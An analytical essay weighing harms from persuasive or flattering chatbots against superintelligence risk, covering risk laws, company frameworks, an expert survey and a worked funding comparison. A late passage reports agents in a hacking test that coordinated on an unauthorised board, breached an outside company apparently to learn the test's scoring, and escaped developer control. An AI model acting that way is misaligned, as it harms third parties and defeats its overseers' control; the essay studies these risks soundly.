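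Suppose that every conversation with a chatbot gives the user one unit of benefit, but one conversation in 10,000 also does 20,000 units of damage. The user thinks such a conversation is impossible, and would expect it to do only 100 units of damage if it did happen. Each conversation seems to the user to be worth 1 unit, but its true average value is −1. After 1,000 conversations, the user has a 90 per cent chance of never having had a damaging one, so experience will usually reinforce the mistake.

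Lee and colleagues prove that misperception doesn't change the best choice in their model if there is only one decision or the world has only two possible states, but it can with three states and two steps. They conclude that people's choices can get further from the best ones as situations become more complicated or decisions reach further into the future. People also need to correct their perceptions more often when an event is more likely or they misjudge its value more badly.

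The main example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Lee and colleagues claim that only investors' perception of the bank changed during its last 72 hours. But a loss of confidence can itself weaken a bank, as in a bank run, so the bank's condition probably changed too.

Behaviour-shaping AI raises the same difficulty, because it can change its users' perceptions while they use it. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, people rated the flattering answers as better, so a chatbot could make its users less able to see the risk it poses. The theory describes precisely how people can miss a danger for a long time, but it isn't evidence that chatbots have hidden dangers of this size.

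### What people gain and lose by using the term

A good name for a risk puts events in the right category, can be tested, and helps people make better forecasts and take suitable action. "Black swan" is the wrong category for AI influence as a whole, because people have already described much of the danger. It fits only the harms nobody has thought of, and nobody can say how many there are.

The claim that this risk is a black swan is also hard to disprove. If no disaster happens, one may still be coming, and if one does happen, somebody can describe it in enough detail to make it look unforeseeable. Dated records of warnings and safety tests would help, because investigators could check after a disaster whether any of them should have led to precautions against it.

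The term's main benefit is that it encourages people to prepare for surprises. Taleb recommends making systems robust to errors rather than focusing on better predictions, and Shackell wants regulation, supply chains and institutions that can survive a range of major shocks. For AI, this could mean releasing updates to a few users first, keeping the previous version ready, and making sure banks and hospitals don't depend on any one model. These measures could limit the damage even from a fault nobody thought to test for.

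Taleb also explains why people neglect this kind of preventive work. He imagines a legislator who makes airlines fit locked cockpit doors in time to prevent the 2001 attacks. The attacks never happen, the airlines resent the cost, and the legislator may lose office over it. An AI company that delays a product because of a vague worry may likewise never find out what it prevented.

The main problem with the term is that people who think an event is unpredictable have less reason to measure or forecast it. Paté-Cornell accepts that risk analysis can't predict catastrophes, but recommends monitoring warning signs and near-misses, and examining whether an organisation's incentives make errors more likely. Researchers can do the same for AI influence, for example by tracking how many people rely on the same model.

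Taleb's doubts about forecasting are still partly justified, because forecasts of rare events are hard to check. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), then averages the results, so a lower score is better. If a harmful event happens once in ten years, someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance every year scores 0.09, and someone who gave it no chance scores 0.10. Even after ten years, the scores barely distinguish a well-judged forecast from one that missed the danger completely.

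Near-misses are more common than disasters, so forecasters can learn more from them. If several faulty chatbot updates reached the public every year, we could find out within a few years who was good at predicting them. The same people might still fail to predict the rare update that caused a disaster, particularly if it went wrong in a new way.

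## How do laws, AI companies and expert surveys class this risk?

Lawmakers and AI companies disagree about what kind of danger AI influence is. The catastrophic-risk laws in California and New York leave most of it out, but the European Union's code of practice includes harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion as a frontier risk. Much of the disagreement is about whether to look for one disastrous event or for harm spread across many people.

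An imaginary case helps to compare them. Over two years, a popular chatbot worsens the mental health of a million people. It flatters some, feeds the suspicions of others, and keeps many away from their friends. Some users die by suicide, but nobody can identify a single incident that caused the harm.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

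- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition as California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same threshold of 50 people, the same single-incident requirement and the same three causes. An earlier version used the term "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier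 AI Models*, 2026).

The imaginary chatbot could easily do enough damage to qualify. If one in 10,000 of the people it harmed died, that would be 100 deaths, though the scholarly threshold is 10 million. But the deaths would follow separate conversations over two years, not a single incident. A lawyer might argue that one faulty update, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, is a single incident, but the model would still have to do one of the three listed things. Flattering a suicidal person is hard to fit into the list of crimes, and a chatbot that behaves as its training shaped it to has not obviously evaded anyone's control.

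The laws do cover some harmful influence. Theft includes theft by false pretences, so a model that carried out a billion-dollar fraud by itself could qualify even if it only talked to its victims. But New York's act doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a rumour that made a bank's shares worthless would not qualify on that basis.

The California and New York laws apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They don't cover ordinary recommender systems or companion apps that run on smaller models. Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but would not have to report that a million users had become more depressed.

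These limits suit the laws' purpose. California's legislature was concerned about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a single incident gives officials something definite to investigate. Legislators can also deal with other harms separately. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are considering bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. So the fact that "catastrophic risk" excludes the imaginary case doesn't mean legislators judged that the harm would be small.

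The definition of catastrophic risk may be slow to change, however. California's Department of Technology must regularly review what counts as a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review this definition. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses a broader category, systemic risk. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models when those risks have a significant impact because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm does not have to come from one incident.

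The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the act's requirements for these models. It names four systemic risks to assess. Three are similar to those on California's list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which roughly means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

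The imaginary chatbot only partly fits this description. A million people are a large population, but nobody set out to distort their beliefs. If the chatbot had learned to flatter people because flattery earned better ratings, regulators would have to decide whether that counted as strategic.

The code also calls for developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to public health. That gives regulators a better reason to include the imaginary case, since a million people becoming mentally unwell is clearly a public health problem. The developer could still object that the harm did not come from the advanced capabilities the category is meant to cover, because a much weaker model can also flatter people.

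### What AI companies test for

AI companies' own frameworks set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this ability if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. DeepMind's manipulation experiments were one attempt to measure this ability. The threshold is about misuse, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that harms people by accident.

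OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the revised criteria. A risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

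The imaginary chatbot might meet the severity criterion, but its harm would build up over two years. The deaths would be irreversible, though many of the other users might recover. A slow harm can therefore be very large and still fit these criteria poorly. OpenAI may test for such a harm elsewhere, as it promised for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update.

Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason. In the October 2024 version of its policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it set no threshold because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. That is a reasonable argument against setting a precise threshold, but poor understanding is also a reason to do more tests.

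These company positions date from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed by late 2026. Companies often rewrite their frameworks and usually don't need anyone's permission.

### Acute and chronic risks

The British government separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, while a chronic risk gradually damages the economy, communities or national security. The government's 2023 National Risk Register lists AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, so chronic risks can be severe. It adds that AI could also contribute to acute risks.

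The imaginary chatbot is a good example of a chronic risk. A bank run caused by chatbots would be acute, so AI influence belongs in both categories. Officials who put it all in one category could miss either the slow damage or the sudden shock.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, also splits the subject, placing deliberate manipulation under malicious use and the effects of AI companions under systemic risks. It found that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments, but found little evidence of widespread manipulation outside them. It also reported that companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of increasing loneliness and less social contact. The report does not rank these risks.

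### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

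The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

Suppose an expert gives a risk a 5 per cent chance of negligible harm (1 point), 10 per cent of minor harm (2), 35 per cent of substantial harm (3), 30 per cent of severe harm (4) and 20 per cent of catastrophic harm (5). The average severity is:

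0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

These five risks had the highest averages if organisations and governments took no extra measures against AI risks:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
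| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, so their order means very little.

Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks. It includes emotional dependence on AI, treating a system as a person, trusting it too much, and losing social ties, so it most closely matches the harms people fear from AI companions. But when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance ranked eighth.

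The table doesn't rank manipulation separately. Part of it falls under dangerous capabilities, the category at the top, but that category also includes developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and self-proliferation, so we can't tell how much persuasion contributed to its score.

Other parts of manipulation fall under disinformation and influence, fraud and targeted manipulation, and "loss of consensus reality", meaning that people no longer share the same basic facts. Of the experts, 22.1 per cent chose disinformation and influence as a top concern, and 21.6 per cent chose loss of consensus reality. Some may have chosen both, so between 22 and 44 per cent chose at least one. This is good evidence that many experts worry about AI's effects on public debate.

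### Why overreliance has two such different ranks

The two rankings came from different groups. Only the 111 of 272 people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have found risks outside their own fields more salient, or may have had concerns that the severity scale didn't fully capture.

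The scale probably missed some harms. It covers ten areas, including injury, financial loss, civil rights and privacy, but has no separate category for mental health. An expert who looked only at physical harm might rate a million new cases of depression as negligible if nobody was injured or killed. The harm would be severe if the cases led to 1,000 deaths, or if each person lost $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. It would be catastrophic through financial loss alone only if each person lost $100,000.

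The experts' comments suggest how this could affect the results. One expert ruled out low ratings for overreliance, partly because a lawyer who used a brief containing AI fabrications could easily cost someone $10,000. Another, explaining a top concern, described a gradual, self-reinforcing loss of judgement that would be extremely difficult to reverse. That loss is harder to place on the scale than the lawyer's mistake.

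The loss of judgement might also take longer than the five years the study covered, like the slow decline in the toy model of damage and repair. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the scale's thresholds than a gradual social change doing so.

A steady harm and a possible disaster can also get the same average score. A risk certain to kill 1,000 people scores 4 on this scale. So does a risk with an even chance of killing 50 people or 5 million, although its expected death toll is about 2.5 million.

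### How far to trust the probabilities

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without extra measures. Even with practical safeguards, they gave every risk, including overreliance, at least a 5 per cent chance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, says a 10 per cent chance would be intolerable under most established risk-governance frameworks.

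If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. But if 85 per cent is implausibly high, then the risks overlap a great deal, the individual estimates are too high, or both.

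The estimates may well be too high. The panellists were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had put themselves forward. In earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. One anonymous commenter also treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, a fifth of the study's threshold.

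Saeri and colleagues reply that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This comparison is weak support, because the forecasting question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and 1,000 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

The study's rankings are better evidence of what specialists fear than of how likely each harm is. The researchers also didn't ask how easy or expensive it would be to reduce each risk, which someone deciding where to spend money would need to know.

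## Should this risk come before the risk from superintelligence?

Where a government or charity should spend its next million pounds depends on how bad each danger is, how much the money would achieve, and whether anyone could tell if the spending had worked. People who want to deal with behaviour-shaping AI first mostly appeal to the last two considerations, while those who put superintelligence first mostly appeal to how much humanity could lose.

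### The case for starting with influence

Some harms from AI have already begun, so people can study them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made this argument after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They wanted people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to centre on accountability instead of AGI.

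Researchers can also test remedies for AI influence, for example by giving half of a chatbot's users a less flattering version. They can't run such a trial on a superintelligence because none exists, and if one did, a failed trial might cause the disaster they wanted to prevent. They can test safeguards on weaker systems, but then they have to assume the safeguards would still work on a far more capable one.

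This advantage is smaller than it sounds, since nobody yet knows how much severe mental illness chatbots cause, if any. Writers who put present harms first are also often concerned about other harms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) mentions AI's false statements, misinformation, lost creative work, privacy and algorithmic bias. Only the false statements and misinformation are mainly about what people believe. A good argument for fixing biased software before worrying about superintelligence may not apply to companion chatbots.

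*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to a public statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It also argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. That is a fair challenge to the executives, but a distant danger can still be urgent if protection against it takes a long time to build. A town that expects a flood in 20 years and needs 20 years to build a sea wall should start now.

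Harris connects the two dangers most closely, arguing that people with weakened judgement will handle every other problem worse. Some people who take extinction seriously agree with him. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, point out that if addictive algorithms are adding to a mental health crisis, they will make every other threat harder to deal with. Controlling superintelligence would probably need new laws and international agreements, which voters and officials would have to understand and support. However, the persuasion experiments measured opinions about candidates and policies, and nobody has shown that AI influence makes a country worse at regulating dangerous technology.

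Nearby harms may also be easier to campaign on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is useful advice for campaigners, and several of these writers work for campaigning organisations, but a danger that is harder to campaign on may still be more important.

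### The case for starting with superintelligence

OpenAI withdrew an update that made its chatbot flatter users within days of releasing it, and other companies could learn from the mistake. People might not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure could kill everyone. They would therefore have to do the most important work before they had seen the problem.

The philosopher Huw Price defends a principle he calls "big bang, low bar": people can reasonably ignore a fairly unlikely minor accident, but they should ignore an enormous one only if it is close to impossible. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rocket seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of disaster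 of 1 in 100,000, but the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests that we should accept no higher a risk of AI wiping out humanity than of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at roughly 1 in 10 million. He concludes that critics need very strong evidence before they dismiss the danger. This is a good argument against ignoring superintelligence, but it doesn't show that superintelligence should come first. Pandemics and nuclear war also exceed such a low threshold, and a gradual collapse caused partly by AI might too. Price himself wants people to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

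The claim that social harms leave time for correction is also only partly right. The effects of single conversations mostly fade, and people can change a law or a product that is making them unhappy. But a bank run leaves only hours to respond, and slower harms can go uncorrected for decades if nobody notices them or if those who profit from them block the remedy.

### Comparing two imaginary programmes

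Suppose a charity can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. The numbers here are invented. A healthy life-year is one year lived in full health, so someone who spends a year at half health loses half a healthy life-year.

Programme A makes feeds and chatbots less harmful. AI influence costs the world 2 million healthy life-years a year, which could mean that 20 million people each lose a tenth of a year's health. The programme prevents 10 per cent of this loss for 20 years:

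0.10 × 2,000,000 × 20 = 4,000,000 life-years saved

Programme B pays for research on controlling superintelligence. Extinction would cost 8 billion people an average of 40 more years each, or 320 billion life-years. To match programme A, it has to lower the chance of extinction by:

4,000,000 ÷ 320,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

| Effect of programme B on the chance of extinction | Average life-years saved by B | Better programme |
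|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 in 8,000 | 40 million | B |
| Lowers it by 1 in 80,000 | 4 million | Neither |
| Lowers it by 1 in 800,000 | 400,000 | A |
| Raises it by 1 in 80,000 | −4 million | A |

People who compare programmes by their average results often favour work on extinction, because reducing the risk by 1 in 80,000 sounds easy to achieve. But the ranking reverses if the estimated reduction is ten times too high, and estimates of small risks can be wrong by more than that. NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000 in their estimates of the Space Shuttle's chance of failure, even though it had already flown many times.

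The estimate for programme B combines a guess about how likely extinction is with a guess about what share of that risk the research would remove. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. If that is right, programme B has to remove only one part in 4,000 of the risk, compared with one part in 80 if the true chance is 0.1 per cent. No experiment could directly check whether the research would remove either share.

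The charity can't reject programme B just because it will probably fail. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the research achieves nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 1 in 8,000. The average reduction is still 1 in 80,000, so the programmes still tie. But the charity should also consider whether the research could do harm, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the research has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 80,000 and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, its average benefit falls to 800,000 life-years.

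The figures for programme A could be wrong too. If AI influence causes only a tenth of the assumed loss, programme A saves only 400,000 life-years. But a good trial could reveal this within a few years, and the charity could then move its money elsewhere. It might never find out whether programme B had worked, because if no extinction happened, it couldn't tell whether the research had prevented one.

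The total of 320 billion life-years covers only people alive now. Counting everyone who might otherwise be born would make the estimated loss from extinction much larger, and the reduction needed for a tie much smaller. Someone who thinks we owe more to living people than to possible future ones would give those later lives less weight. Better data on AI won't settle that disagreement, because it is about ethics.

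Harris's argument could favour programme A in the same way. If better public judgement also lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000, programme A would save another 4 million life-years, doubling its value. But this figure is at least as hard to verify as the one for programme B, and anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities has to distrust both.

### Precaution

Some people think it is a mistake to compare averages when one possible outcome is ruin. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb and colleagues, defines ruin as a loss that nobody can recover from, like that of a gambler with no money left to bet. They argue that if an action might cause ruin that spreads through a whole system, the people who want to take it should have to show that it is safe.

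They give two reasons. The first is that a small risk becomes a large one if people keep taking it. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of being ruined. The second is that ruin lasts for ever, so they treat its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no benefit can outweigh it. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread beyond anyone's control, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do only local damage.

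A superintelligence that could kill everyone clearly falls under this rule. AI influence fits it less well. It can be systemic, since more than a billion people use a small family of models, and Taleb and colleagues' objection to planting the same crop everywhere seems relevant. But nobody has shown that the damage would be irreversible. Taleb and colleagues also argue that small shocks don't add up in a system that can recover from them. A coffee cup survives millions of small earthquakes, although one large one would break it. If societies are like the cup, gradual harms lead to ruin only if they weaken a society's ability to recover, as they do in the second version of the toy model.

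If ruin counts as infinite harm, the precautionary principle can't rank two dangers that could both cause it. The average loss from each is infinite, even if one has a 1 in 2 chance of happening and the other 1 in 80,000. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are so unlikely that people can treat them as zero, but deciding which ones still requires judging tiny probabilities. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post, calls their argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute.

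The rule is also meant for deciding whether to do something risky, such as releasing a model. It helps less with dividing a research budget, since funding studies of chatbots doesn't expose anyone to ruin.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes another difficulty with precaution. The result depends on how many decisions we consider together. Suppose each new AI model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe but brings large medical benefits. A regulator assessing a single model will probably approve it, but one assessing 1,000 such models together will see a risk of about 9.5 per cent and may want to stop. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which approach to take, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider decisions one at a time, as they have with climate change.

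She also questions the hope that a serious accident would frighten governments into acting. An accident might prompt action on a sudden danger, but a society can become steadily more fragile without any visible failure. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the financial crisis, but because they could borrow from one another when they ran short, nothing prompted stricter rules. Vredenburgh recommends testing how well social systems would withstand a shock, as central banks now stress-test banks. Her argument weakens the case for leaving slow harms until later, because extra time is useful only if someone is checking for damage.

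### Does one worry crowd out the other?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price reports that it also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The BMJ piece similarly claims that present harms look trivial beside the end of humanity. Both assume that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

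Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five news headlines about existential threats from AI, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely the harms were or how much impact they would have.

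The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not appear in the next, larger experiment. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

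This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or misinformation. But the experiments don't show what years of such coverage would do, and they measured public concern, not funding or law. People can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have a limited number of meetings. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

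The evidence about laws is thinner and mixed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite critics who think that bills such as California's SB 1047, which the governor rejected, drew American lawmakers towards speculative future threats. The state's later law does leave out most slow harms from AI influence. But the EU's code of practice covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control, so legislators don't have to choose between them. Researchers could find out whether extinction research takes money from other work by tracing where its funders' money came from. It takes money from studies of chatbots, for example, only if its donors would otherwise have funded those studies rather than an unrelated cause such as the arts.

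### Is superintelligence still speculative?

Sceptics have long said that nobody can do useful work on a danger this remote. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fearing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors based the danger on the idea that AI would become conscious or start to fear its own death, but the better arguments for concern don't need either assumption. Few authors considered who owns the technology, what infrastructure it needs or how people would respond.

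These are serious weaknesses in the academic literature, but they don't show that its conclusions are false. Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and other work without peer review, although they note that much of the debate takes place there. They also collected the papers for their review in September 2024, so it doesn't cover anything that AI agents have done since.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

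In the attack, AI agents cooperated in a way that nobody had authorised and damaged an outside company's security, apparently because this could help them with an ordinary goal. Critics used to call this kind of behaviour science fiction. The attack is much weaker evidence of a danger to human survival, because the agents were already taking part in a hacking test and OpenAI moved to contain them once it realised they were probably responsible. It is no longer speculative to claim that AI agents can escape their developers' control, but it is still speculative to claim that they could kill everyone. Similarly, researchers have observed AI flattering and persuading people, but they have not observed it ruining a society.

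Some of the companies building these systems now want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Critics have suspected since 2023 that large companies use such warnings to influence regulation in their own favour. A company's actions are better evidence of its concern when they cost it money. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This suggests that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, though it may also have wanted to protect its reputation.

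Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive still differ widely. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw roughly a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published the next month, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Someone could accept both forecasts, since they are about different events, but they imply very different amounts of time to prepare. If AGI is more than 20 years away, the imaginary charity could finish programme A first. If it is two years away, waiting would be reckless, although that may also be too little time for new research to achieve much.

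Sceptics also argue that, whenever capable systems arrive, they can do little damage until people connect them to important services. Hospitals, armies and power companies can make those connections slowly and undo them if something goes wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that each new model brings disaster closer. But the argument has a limit, because in the Hugging Face attack the agents reached a company that had not agreed to give them access.

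### Other ways to divide the problem

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that near-term and long-term problems are connected, although much of this debate treats the two terms as the names of rival camps. Present policies and research could shape what happens much later, so people worried about the distant future have a reason to care about them. People working on present harms could learn from the other group's forecasting and planning for unlikely events.

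Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects would come, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. Answering these separately shows why behaviour-shaping AI is hard to place:

| Question | A flattering chatbot | Gradual loss of public judgement | Uncontrolled superintelligence |
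|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | It exists | It exists or soon could | Far more capable than people |
| When would the harm come? | Now | Over years or decades | Unknown, perhaps suddenly |
| How certain is it? | Experiments and a real incident | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Theory, and incidents with weaker systems |
| How extreme could it be? | Severe for some users | Very large if it spread and lasted | Human extinction |

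The gradual loss of judgement is both a near-term and a long-term problem, because existing or slightly better AI could cause it but the effects would come many years later. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that dividing into near-term and long-term camps could lead researchers to neglect this kind of problem. They focused on it in their own research because they thought others had neglected it.

The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who used a survey to argue that most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. But Bostrom's case for worrying about it didn't assume that it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether work on it now could help, which the survey didn't address.

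*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends the methods companies already use to manage many risks together. Managers place each risk on a chart by its likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company, for instance, has to both prevent spills this year and plan for a future in which its whole business may have to change.

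A chart makes people state their assumptions, but it can't settle the dispute about small probabilities. Sætra and Danaher tentatively give human extinction a low likelihood and a very high impact, and the choice between the two imaginary programmes depends on how low that likelihood is. Some critics would also refuse to fill in the chart, because they think listing extinction beside discrimination already gives too much influence to people whose motives they distrust. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

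People can sometimes agree on a policy without accepting one another's reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea they borrow from law. One person might support independent audits of AI because they fear manipulation, and another because they fear losing control of it. Stix and Maas regard such agreements as a stopgap and warn that a vague one achieves nothing. If everyone agrees only that developers should be responsible, for example, developers still won't know what to do.

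### Measures that help with both, and measures that compete

Several specific measures would help with both dangers:

- Outside experts could test models before release, both for flattery and manipulation and for attempts to get around safeguards.
- Companies could release models gradually, which would limit the damage from a disobedient agent as well as from a flattering chatbot.
- Governments could require reports of slow harms to users as well as security failures, so that one investigating body could look for patterns in both.
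- Countries could restrict the military use of AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* points out that a flawed and fairly simple system could cause a disaster if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

People on both sides have noticed this overlap. The Noema essay is sceptical about extinction but argues that dealing with present problems could also guard against longer-term ones. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* takes the risk of extinction seriously and argues that solving current problems could help prevent it. The overlap is only partial, because a chatbot that doesn't flatter its users might still be very good at hacking.

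Other measures compete for money and skilled people. Researchers would learn almost nothing about containing AI agents from the very large trials needed to find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, and better containment wouldn't help someone who has stopped seeing friends because of a companion app. A pause in training more powerful models would give safety researchers time, but people would keep using existing chatbots and feeds.

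A measure against one danger can also make the other worse. If governments let only a few trusted companies run powerful models, preventing a loss of control might be easier, but more people would depend on the same models, so a faulty update would affect more of them at once. Companies that monitor private conversations for dangerous requests could also learn more about how to influence their users. Publishing models for anyone to download has the opposite effects, because independent researchers can examine them for manipulation, but nobody can recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous.

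A charity with a limited budget could begin with the shared measures, provided they don't cost much more than specialised ones, because they are useful even if one of the two dangers turns out to be small. It would then need a guess about 1 in 80,000 only when deciding how to spend the rest.
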